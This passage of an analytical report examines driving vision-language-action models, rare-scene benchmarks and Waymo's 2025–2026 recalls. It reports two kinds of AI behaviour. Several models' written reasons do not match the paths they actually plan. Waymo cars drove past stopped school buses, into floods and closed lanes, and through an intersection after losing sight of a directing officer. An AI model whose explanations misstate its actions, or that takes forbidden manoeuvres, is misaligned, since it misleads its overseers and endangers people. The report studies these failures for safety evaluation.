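NVIDIA has since built larger and smaller models. Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, has a newer VLM, more reinforcement learning and support for navigation instructions, according to NVIDIA (2026). Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion parameters and uses views from all around the car (NVIDIA, *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*). It is meant for carmakers to distil into compact models that run in the vehicle, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*. In November 2026 the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reported on Alpamayo 2 Edge, which also combines causal reasoning with a path decoder.

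*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a model distilled for speed may keep the driving gains from training with reasoning but lose the link between its reasons and its actions. The model's explanations would then be less useful to engineers, even if its scores stayed the same.

### One model to reason and another to steer

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates the reasoning from the steering. One language model reasons about the scene and writes an instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously while adjusting slightly left around a construction site. A second model receives the instruction and the camera image, but not the first model's reasoning, and outputs the path. The researchers had Google's Gemini write the detailed training instructions from recorded drives, so that each one described what the car did.

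SteerVLA scored 90.71 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. SimLingo, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, scored 85.94. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. On 80 routes that the researchers classed as long-tail, SteerVLA scored 91.91 and SimLingo scored 83.87.

Nearly all of the long-tail gain came from three kinds of scene where something blocks the usual way through. The score rose from 62.66 to 96.50 in construction zones, from 68.91 to 86.33 at traffic accidents and from 76.86 to 100 at blocked intersections. It barely changed when another vehicle ran a red light, and it fell from 100 to 95 with jaywalking pedestrians. This roughly fits the hypothesis, since a car at a blocked road has to decide what to do, while a car facing a pedestrian who steps out mainly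 has to brake quickly. But there were only five or ten routes of each kind. The training drives also came from the same simulator, so "long-tail" here means rare on real roads rather than new to the model.

Much of the benefit may also have come from splitting the job between two models rather than from better reasoning. Doing this with SimLingo's original instructions as training data raised the overall score from 85.94 to 88.81. Adding reasoning traces and more detailed instructions raised it to 90.71.

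Gemini's web knowledge alone was not enough. Without any driving-specific training, it described one of the construction scenes roughly correctly but struggled to state what the car should do next.

SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to respond. The simulator pauses during that time, but a car on the road at 30 miles per hour would travel about 34 metres. Gao, Tan and colleagues had not tried to speed it up and expect standard techniques to help, but the system would need to be many times faster to drive a real car. It also misses emergency vehicles approaching from behind because its only camera faces forward, and it often fails to recover after a badly timed lane change.

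DiffVLA++ (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps two complete planners and chooses between them. The researchers argue that language-based planners have useful general knowledge but are weak at three-dimensional geometry, so they sometimes propose paths a car can't physically follow. Conventional end-to-end planners have the opposite problem. The one in DiffVLA++ starts from 8,192 typical paths, which the researchers extracted from human driving, and adjusts them to the scene. This keeps its paths realistic but gives it little understanding of unusual situations.

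A scoring network then predicts how well each proposed path would do on measures such as collisions, driving direction and progress, and the system follows the path with the higher total score. On a difficult benchmark, the language-based planner scored 48.0 and the conventional one 43.7. The combined system scored 49.12 on a public leaderboard, but because that figure comes from a different evaluation, it doesn't show how much combining the planners helped. The researchers also merged the two planners' outputs offline rather than running the planners together, as a car would have to.

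The scoring network makes the combination possible, but it gives the most weight to driving in the correct direction. Like any strict check for traffic violations, it might therefore reject the right path when a flagger sends traffic into the oncoming lane.

### A lane closed by cones

A diagonal line of cones might close the right-hand lane of a freeway while the painted lines still show it as open. A human driver would ignore the paint and merge left, but a VLA could go wrong at several points.

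The model might not detect the cones early enough. At the image size in NVIDIA's example, a cone 70 centimetres tall and 100 metres away is about six pixels high in the telephoto view and between one and two in the wide-angle view. Each token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so the patch containing the cone is mostly asphalt. At 65 miles per hour, the car reaches the cone in under three and a half seconds.

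The reasoning trace might leave out the cones or draw the wrong conclusion from them. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1's trace for a construction site omitted the barriers and described following a red car at a steady speed. Afterwards, the trace correctly described moving right to avoid the barriers. NVIDIA also found a label in an earlier dataset that mentioned cones and a digger, then gave them as the reason to keep going straight at the same speed. A model that learned from labels like this could recognize roadworks and still drive into them.

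Even a reasoning trace that describes the scene correctly might name the wrong manoeuvre. Shifting within the lane is right for a barrier that sticks out slightly from the side, but a diagonal line of cones requires a full lane change, and probably a search for a gap in the traffic. If the model only shifts within the lane, the car runs out of room as the cones close it off.

The path decoder might then ignore the instruction. It has direct access to the image tokens, in which the painted lines look the same as usual, and nearly all its training examples follow such lines. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) includes a case with construction barricades among the scenes where Alpamayo 1.5's explanation didn't match its behaviour.

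The car also has to stay out of the closed lane after merging. Alpamayo-R1's video covers only two seconds, so a closure sign one kilometre back is no longer in the input. If the cones are widely spaced or some have fallen over, the model has to infer again that the lane is closed.

### Do the models use the images?

A model can give a sensible answer about a driving scene without using the picture. For example, if it is asked what a car at a green light will do, it can answer "go" and usually be right. This is a serious weakness in a novel situation, where the usual answer is often wrong.

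DriveBench (Xie et al., 2025) tested twelve vision-language models on questions about driving scenes, giving them clear images, degraded images or no image at all. When the image was poor or missing, the models often still gave plausible answers, based on general knowledge or clues in the question. A sensible description of a scene is therefore weak evidence that a model used the camera image. The models were answering questions rather than driving, though, and newer ones may do better.

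Manalu and colleagues summarize a similar finding about planning from Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without images, reasoning, and background information given as text. Planning could stay accurate without the images or the reasoning, but got worse without the background text. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a by-product of planning rather than a cause of it.

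Manalu and colleagues' own experiments give more encouraging evidence that VLAs use camera images. They studied four existing models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. Blanking the cameras moved the planned paths by between 2.4 and 3.3 metres on average, so all four relied substantially on the images. For three of the models, they also edited video to erase an object that the model had given as its reason for acting, along with the object's shadows and reflections. The erased object consistently disappeared from the new explanations.

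This is good evidence that the explanations depend on what is in the picture, at least for objects the model has already noticed. Overlooking an object is the more worrying failure in a novel scene, but the test could not cover it because the researchers could erase only objects that a model had mentioned.

### Does the stated reason cause the action?

Manalu and colleagues tested this by changing the text while keeping the images the same. They replaced a model's explanation with one that called for a different manoeuvre, for example, then measured how far the planned path moved. Since any rewording can shift a path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

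Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

Here D is the average distance between two planned paths. The researchers then compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

For AutoVLA and ORION, the meaning of the text made little difference. Changing the meaning moved the path by an average of about 3 per cent of the camera effect, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved it by about 16 per cent. Both models seem to need some text in that position but make little use of its content. An instruction to go the opposite way affected ORION no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

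Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded consistently to changes in meaning, and these effects were 14 to 19 per cent as large as the camera effect. Alpamayo-R1 responded strongly to one of the three kinds of edit that changed the meaning, but hardly at all to the other two.

A weak response to false text is partly desirable. If the explanation is "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, the car should follow the image. But the hypothesis holds only if the language model's knowledge changes what the car does. If the path barely responds to the explanation, that knowledge must either reach the path in some other way or not reach it at all.

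The benefit may come during training. Learning to explain a scene may teach a model to represent cones and pedestrians in a way that also helps the path decoder, even if the decoder later ignores the words. NVIDIA's main comparison can't rule this out, because NVIDIA compared models that were trained differently instead of switching off the reasoning in one trained model.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went in the direction they had stated. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though changing its text had little effect. Its explanations may describe the action accurately without causing it. Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both no better than a coin toss.

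The Alpamayo result may be less damning than it looks, because the researchers judged direction by where the planned path ended. The endpoint can miss the small shifts within a lane that Alpamayo's training labels include, since the car returns to the centre afterwards. And on a left-hand bend, a car that moves slightly right to avoid a barrier will still finish to the left of where it started. A fairer test would measure the car's position relative to its lane as it passes the obstacle.

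NVIDIA's researchers had already identified mismatches between text and path as a weakness of training by imitation alone. They added reinforcement learning, which raised agreement between the two from 62 to 85 per cent in their own tests. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 lacks this training while Alpamayo 1.5 has it, which could explain why version 1.5 responds more consistently to meaning. But version 1.5 also has a newer VLM, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

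*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* argues that reasoning should constrain, guide or verify the action, not just accompany it. Wang and colleagues mention run-time safety checks as one possible use for written reasoning. A car could run something like NVIDIA's matching program as it drives, and slow down or ask for help when the text and the path don't match. This check would miss a mistake that appears in both, such as treating the patrol car in a traffic break as a slow vehicle to overtake.

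## How well do driving models score on tests made of rare scenes?

On the best-known public test of rare scenes, which Waymo released in 2025, the leading models now score about as well as the drives recorded by Waymo's cars. But the test comes with training recordings of the same kinds of scene, so it mostly measures how models handle uncommon situations they could have trained on. In a simulator test where researchers changed familiar scenes into new ones, models' success rates fell by more than a fifth on average.

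### How Waymo found its scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long. Of these, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation (checking a model during development) and 1,505 for the final test. The paper gives the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds add up to about 22 hours. A model receives video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and a command to go straight, left or right, but no lidar data or map. It must output the car's future positions at quarter-second intervals over the next five seconds.

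To find the scenes, Waymo's engineers wrote rules to search its automatically labelled driving logs and used Gemini to look for unusual objects. In one batch of 6,391,012 miles, the automated search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers then kept about 30 per cent of those miles, or 0.03 per cent of all driving. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a related competition, gives 0.003 per cent, but the mileage supports 0.03 per cent.

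At a rate of 0.03 per cent, someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would cover about four such miles, so most of these scenes are uncommon rather than extraordinary.

Waymo sorted the scenes into eleven categories. Six are construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles cutting in, and special vehicles. Two more cover manoeuvres on single-lane and multi-lane roads. "Foreign object debris" includes animals and furniture as well as flooded roads and roadside fires. "Spotlight" contains scenes that people picked as especially challenging, and the last category is for everything else. Examples in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 miles per hour.

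Some categories go beyond strange objects. The construction scenes include uniformed people directing traffic, and the special-vehicle scenes include emergency vehicles blocking the road, the closest match to a traffic break. Some cities appear only in the test set, so a few scenes are also in unfamiliar places.

### The Rater Feedback Score

For each scene, trained raters find the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. Software proposes up to 64 paths the car could take from there and narrows them down, usually to fewer than twelve. The raters choose three, at least one of them good, and score each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a path has several faults.

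The Rater Feedback Score then compares the model's path with each of the three, at three and five seconds into the future:

s = r × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

m = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat)

Here r is the raters' score for that path, Δ_long and Δ_lat are the model's distances from it along and across the direction of travel, and τ_long and τ_lat are the tolerances. At 25 miles per hour or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They are smaller at lower speeds, falling to half these values at walking pace. The highest of the three values of s is used. The final score is the average of the results at the two times, with a minimum of 4. A model's overall result is the mean of its scores in the eleven categories.

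Suppose a truck has stopped in the lane and the car is approaching at 30 miles per hour. The raters give 10 to changing lanes, 7 to stopping behind the truck and 2 to squeezing past it. The model changes lanes. At three seconds the car is half a metre to the side of where the top-rated path would put it and 3 metres behind, which is within tolerance, so it scores 10. At five seconds it is 2.7 metres to the side, or 1.5 times the tolerance, so it scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, about 3.2. The average of the two scores is 6.6.

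If the model had squeezed past the truck instead, its score would have risen from 2 to 4, the minimum. A harmless path that resembles none of the three paths also gets 4, so an average score can't show how often a model would have crashed.

### Distance from the recorded path

Older tests usually measure the average distance between the model's path and the one the recorded car took. This works fairly well on an empty road, where there is only one sensible thing to do. But suppose a box is in the middle of the road and the recorded car passed two metres to the left of it. A model that passes two metres to the right is four metres from the recorded path, while a model that hits the box is only two metres away and scores better. *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) also argues that a single expert path can't measure decisions in scenes with several valid manoeuvres.

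Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between distance error and Rater Feedback Score across 19 submissions to Waymo's test. The WayNet model, for example, had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower score than most of the others.

Waymo also checked the ratings in a simulator where other road users could react to the car. The supplement to the later conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), reports that the raters' favourite path was also the best one in simulation 82 per cent of the time, judged on collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar measures. Choosing by distance error picked the best path 51 per cent of the time. This is good evidence for the ratings, but weaker evidence for the formula, which has to score paths that no rater saw.

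### Leading models match the recorded drives

Waymo held a competition on the dataset in 2025. Its baseline, a much simplified version of its research model EMMA, scored slightly below the first model in the table. The model in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) finished first. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit to the leaderboard.

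Three later systems did better. *DriveMA* (2026) uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) adds a controller to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 that adjusts how strongly the written reasoning affects the path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model.

| Model | Published | Rater Feedback Score (test set) |
|---|---|---|
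| Swin-Trajectory | 2025 | 7.543 |
| Poutine | June 2025 | 7.986 |
| DriveMA-4B | May 2026 | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with controller | October 2026 | 8.135 |
| GGDriver | November 2026 | 8.110 |

The 8.135 appears to be the highest published score as of early December 2026. Rowe and colleagues report that the paths the recorded cars actually drove score 8.13, but that is on the validation set, where scores can differ from those on the test set. An earlier version of Poutine, for example, scored 8.12 on validation and 7.91 on the test. The 8.13 also isn't a purely human score, because Waymo's recordings mix manual and autonomous driving.

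Much of the score seems to reflect ordinary driving skill. A general vision-language model with no driving training scored 5.59 on the validation set. After training on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan, without any of Waymo's rare scenes, it scored 7.74, within 0.4 points of the recorded drives. The top systems now differ by a few hundredths of a point.

The overall average also hides lower scores on some types of scenes. GGDriver scored 8.77 in construction zones but 7.85 with cyclists. DriveMA's smaller model scored 8.06 overall but only 7.25 on the Spotlight scenes, which were chosen for their difficulty.

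GGDriver first proposes 64 paths from a coarse summary of the scene. It then projects each path into the camera images, examines them at full resolution along that path, and uses those details to rank the paths. This should help with small objects such as distant cones. Using this method, GGDriver beat several much larger models that reason in words, although it was trained only by imitation. Poutine also did slightly better without reasoning in words at test time. Training with written explanations raised its validation score from 7.94 to 8.12, but the score fell to 8.08 when it wrote out its reasoning.

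### KITScenes LongTail

A newer dataset from Germany is stricter about crashes. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded a thousand nine-second scenes in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. They looked for road closures, accidents, construction, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 kilometres per hour, and also included some ordinary intersections. Each scene has an instruction such as "overtake truck driving on the right".

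Their Multi-Maneuver Score compares the model's path with three reference paths for the scene, which can be of five kinds:

| Closest reference path | Score |
|---|---|
| What the expert driver did | 10 |
| Right manoeuvre at the wrong speed | 7 |
| Reasonable path that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| Leaves the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crash | 0 |

The first three lose up to two points for jerky or winding driving, and a looser match lowers the score further. A path that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 before any deduction for comfort.

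Wagner and colleagues tested thirteen models without training them on the dataset. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 had the highest average score, 5.06, followed by Alpamayo 1.5 with 4.69. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 scored 4.40 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05, although these general models saw only the front camera image. Two older end-to-end driving models, UniAD and DMAD, scored 3.29 and 3.52.

The expert driver's own actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when the researchers reduced them to simple commands and replayed them through a model of the car's motion, so a score of 5 is better than it sounds. Still, even Alpamayo 2 had a median score of 3.5, so its typical path did not match the expert's well.

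The researchers conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes. The averages mostly support this, and general models did well even with a single image. But AutoVLA, which also reasons in words, scored 3.13, below UniAD and DMAD. The models also differ in size and training data, so reasoning may not explain the difference in scores.

The models' paths often didn't match their written reasoning, departing from at least one stated action in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the model. For eight of the ten reasoning models, carrying out the stated actions directly scored better than the model's own path. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, whose own paths scored better. Hiding the reasoning from Alpamayo 2's path decoder hardly changed its score (5.06 to 5.10). Seo and Joa found a somewhat larger effect in simulation, where Alpamayo 1.5 passed 252 of 300 scenes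 with its reasoning and 243 without, but they ran each scene only once, so the difference may be partly chance.

*VLADBench* (2025) tests an earlier step by giving vision-language models questions with fixed answers about traffic rules, objects and what the car should do next. A good result shows that a model knows something about driving, but not that it would plan a safe path.

### What a Driving Score of 89 means

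All the path scores so far come from open-loop tests, in which the model's plan never moves the car. Bench2Drive, the CARLA test used for SteerVLA, is the most widely used closed-loop test. It has 220 short routes, five for each of 44 types of scenario, according to *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026).

Its Driving Score works as follows, according to *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026):

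DS = 100 × average over routes of (R × P₁ × P₂ × …)

R is the fraction of the route the car completed, and each P is a multiplier below 1 for one infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. If a collision had a multiplier of 0.6, a car that hit something once and then finished the route would score 60. The separate Success Rate counts only routes the car finished without such an infraction. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Bench2Drive leaves slow driving out of the Driving Score and reports it separately.

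Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriver-RAG*, reported a Driving Score of 89.12 for a model that looks up similar past scenes before it plans. SteerVLA scored slightly higher, at 90.71. VLADriver-RAG's Success Rate was 70.42 per cent, or about 155 clean routes and 65 failures. Since a clean route scores 100, the failed routes must have averaged about 63, which is what one would expect if the car usually finished the route after one serious mistake. A model can therefore score near 89 while failing three routes in ten.

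According to *Bench2Drive-Plan*, most planners still have difficulty with accident and construction scenes, junctions without traffic lights, leaving a parking space and giving way to emergency vehicles. Highway driving and ordinary turns are easier.

Doing well on Waymo's test doesn't guarantee a good score on Bench2Drive. GGDriver is close to the top on the Waymo test but has a Driving Score of only 72.18 on Bench2Drive. Part of the difference may come from CARLA's artificial images, but a model that plans well for five seconds can also drive badly when its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later.

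Some of Bench2Drive's secondary measures are unreliable. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the benchmark's comfort score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort score and time spent standing still was 0.97.

### Changing a familiar scene

In 2024 Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan, a closed-loop test of whether motion planners can generalize to realistic but rare scenarios. They found that neither rule-based nor learned planners could get through its scenes safely. The test gave planners the positions of nearby objects instead of camera images, so it couldn't show how a complete end-to-end model would do.

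Complete models have improved a lot on Bench2Drive since then, but its official training set covers 44 interactive scenarios of its own, as *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes. A high score could come from learning those situations well. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, designed a test to check. They made 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard scenario and the other a changed version that the models had not trained on. Five of the seven learned models gave these results:

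| Model | Success on familiar routes | Success on changed routes |
|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (given exact object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and lidar) | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| ORION | 52.0% | 46.0% |

The researchers extended a rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data to cover the new scenes. It succeeded on 97.0 per cent of the familiar routes and 95.3 per cent of the changed ones, so the changed routes were possible to complete. The seven learned models lost an average of 22.8 per cent of their success rate on the changed routes. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, lost 30.6 per cent, so pretraining on images and text did not prevent the drop.

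How far scores fell depended on what had changed. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined the Driving Score and Success Rate into one measure for the four strongest models. The measure fell by 7 per cent when the car only had to brake for something that looked different, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. It fell by 34 per cent when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54 per cent when it needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

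In one of these scenes, a group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead, and the car has to stay behind them, much as it would stay behind a slow vehicle in a traffic break. SimLingo hit the pedestrians in 87 per cent of cases, and often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. In another scene, trucks or hay bales block the whole road. TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in front of it but still planned to continue at full speed. All four models also drove into a wall across the road. In most versions of that scene, the wall had a photograph of a street printed on it.

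### Test scores and real cars

Five seconds is too short to test many novel situations, such as a traffic break, which can last several minutes. A model could get full marks on an open-loop test by slowing correctly, even if it would try to pass twenty seconds later. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because realistic simulation of all the cameras would have needed too much computing power. Wagner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between their score and closed-loop results, against −0.45 for distance error (negative because a larger error is worse). Their score's correlation is useful but leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

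The CARLA simulator's streets look artificial, but Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that success there is necessary for real-world driving, though not sufficient. This seems right for models trained in CARLA, since the changed routes were in the same simulator. But a model trained on real video might fail in CARLA just because of the graphics. Simulators that reconstruct real streets, such as AlpaSim, look more realistic, but the other road users in them often can't respond to the car.

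Rare scenes also stop being novel once researchers release them. Waymo's dataset includes 2,037 training recordings from the same categories as the test, and Poutine's last stage of training used the raters' scores from the validation set as its reward. *Impromptu VLA* (2025) goes further, collecting over 80,000 clips of unusual road scenes from existing public datasets for both training and testing. This is a sensible way to improve models, but a rising score may then mean that more kinds of scene have become familiar, not that models handle unfamiliar ones better. Of the tests described here, Fail2Drive addresses this most directly by forbidding training on its scenes. The scenes are public, though, so the rule depends on researchers following it.

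The models in these comparisons are also research models, without a Waymo taxi's extra sensors, map and path checks, so a low score on WOD-E2E is weak evidence that the taxi would fail. Nor would a high score show that a model is ready to carry passengers. Outsiders can test a deployed system if its maker releases the model. *Lao Siji* (2026) tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by running the shipped version unchanged through reconstructed real scenes. Outsiders mostly have to judge robotaxis by what the cars do on the road.

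## What happens when Waymo's driverless cars meet the unexpected?

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls because its driverless cars had made mistakes around stopped school buses, on a flooded road, in closed freeway lanes and at intersections where officers were directing traffic. In several of these cases, the car detected what was unusual and still did the wrong thing. The closed lanes are the most informative case because Waymo changed its software in June 2026 and its cars drove into closed lanes again that autumn.

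### What Waymo has to report

Manufacturers in the US have to report safety defects to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns all the affected driverless taxis and corrects a defect by installing new software or by limiting where and when they drive, so a recall doesn't usually involve a workshop. Cars with the same software share its faults, so a single incident can lead to the recall of thousands of them.

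| Filed | Scene | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | New software |

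These reports are better evidence than a bystander's video, because Waymo's engineers can check what the software had detected. But Waymo writes them itself and keeps them short. It left the field for the cause of the defect blank in the reports on school buses, floods and the June construction zones, so its explanations have to come from other parts of the form. The lists of incidents may also be incomplete, because Waymo restricted freeway driving in May over both the incidents it described and "other events" it didn't describe.

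Waymo's earlier recalls were mostly about physical objects. InsideEVs lists a February 2024 recall of 444 cars that had trouble with vehicles being towed, and a June 2024 recall over poles and similar fixed objects. The June recall covered 672 cars, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). A May 2025 recall of 1,212 cars concerned chains and gates (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). Apart from the flood recall, the newer recalls are about whether a car is allowed to pass a bus, use a lane or leave an intersection. In these cases, the cars could detect a clear path but should not have taken it.

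### School buses

Drivers in the US generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation.

Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved off to clear the way.

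The feature for priority vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo did not explain how the new predictions differed. The new method may have predicted that a stopped bus would pull away sooner, so a car waiting in front of it would seem to be in its path. A city fleet meets stopped school buses every school day, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to have caused the problem. A change to one part of the software made the cars worse at handling a familiar situation.

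The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its arm. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring. In October its engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in such cases, and between 5 and 17 November they installed a fix on every affected car. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The last citation was on 14 November, during the rollout, so that car may not have had the fix yet.

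NHTSA was already investigating. Its 3 December letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), describes the incident that prompted the inquiry. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, then turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side. This is compatible with Waymo's explanation, since a car halfway across the front of a bus would be in the bus's way if it were about to leave.

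In the letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered and under what circumstances a car may pass one. For each incident, it also requested video, the path the software had planned, and the movements it had predicted for other road users. With these, investigators could tell whether a car had failed to detect the bus's signals or had detected them and driven on anyway. A company that fails to respond properly risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

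In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars and that most of the violations happened after Waymo had deployed the fix. But the corrected software had been running for about a year on a growing fleet, while the faulty software was in wide use for about two months. We can't tell whether violations became rarer without knowing how many school buses the cars met in each period. Still, a complete fix should have left few violations, so either this one was incomplete or the cars had other problems with school buses that it did not address.

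### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, then drove on at a lower speed. Waymo described the defect as slowing but not stopping on higher-speed roads.

Slowing down is fine for a puddle, but deep water can make a car lose control. A car that can't tell how deep the water is has to weigh two possible mistakes. In a simplified version of the choice, it should stop if

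p × C_enter > (1 − p) × C_stop

Here p is the probability that the water is too deep, C_enter is the harm from driving into deep water, and C_stop is the harm from stopping when the water is shallow. If driving into deep water were fifty times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever p is above about 2 per cent.

Waymo has not published how its software makes this choice, and a learned planner may not calculate these quantities separately. But the formula suggests one reason the defect might appear only on faster roads. An unexpected stop is more dangerous there because another car could hit the taxi from behind, and software that gives this risk too much weight would keep the car moving when it should stop.

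On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA acknowledged these limits as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one. The limits make a car less likely to encounter a flood, but they don't improve how it responds to one. They also depend on Waymo knowing where flooding is likely, so they would probably not help with a burst water main on a dry day.

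### Failing to recognize a scene, or ranking priorities wrongly

A car can drive into a flood because it estimates p too low, which is a failure of recognition, or because it estimates p correctly but gives the wrong weight to the two kinds of harm, which is a failure of priority. A bystander could not tell these failures apart.

According to Waymo, the flood incident was mainly an error of priority. In the school bus incidents, the cars made both kinds of error. They responded to the bus's signals but wrongly calculated that they were in the way, then prioritized clearing the way over staying put. Waymo changed that priority, so a car should now wait for the bus even if it makes the same miscalculation. This is a sensible safeguard, but Waymo described it only for school buses. It did not say whether a car would also stay put if, for example, a flagger were holding it back while a public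 bus waited behind it.

This car had already detected the water, so recordings of drivers turning back at floods would probably be more useful than extra labelled pictures of them. A model trained by imitation could learn from the recordings to turn back as well as to recognise a flood.

### An officer hidden from view

One of the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November 2026 followed a collision and concerns intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. These accounts suggest that the car was waiting at the officer's signal and moved once it could no longer see the officer, although neither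 gives the full sequence.

This is one of the situations Hogan asked about, in which the car loses sight of the person directing it. The car had recognized the officer and obeyed, so seeing the signal and ranking it were not the obvious problem. The car also had to remember the instruction, because an officer's signal to stop still applies when a truck passes between the officer and the car.

The car can't obey an officer's instruction indefinitely, though, because the officer will eventually leave. A detailed map can record where a traffic light is, but officers move around, so the software has to work out whether one who has disappeared from view is hidden or gone. A short memory makes this harder. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, for example, receives only two seconds of video, and a slow bus can block the view for longer than that. Waymo has not disclosed how long its system retains an instruction.

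Waymo finished installing an update for this problem on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

### Freeway construction zones, April to June 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo stated that the cars did not recognize the signs. The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars arrived. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

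On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

A passenger's account shows how the first of these might happen. Elliot Slade, who was in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge, where "the lanes were kind of all merging". Freeway cones are far enough apart for a car to fit between them. If vehicles are closing in on one side, software that gives too little weight to a coned-off lane may rate the gap between two cones as the safest way out. A check only for collisions would approve that path.

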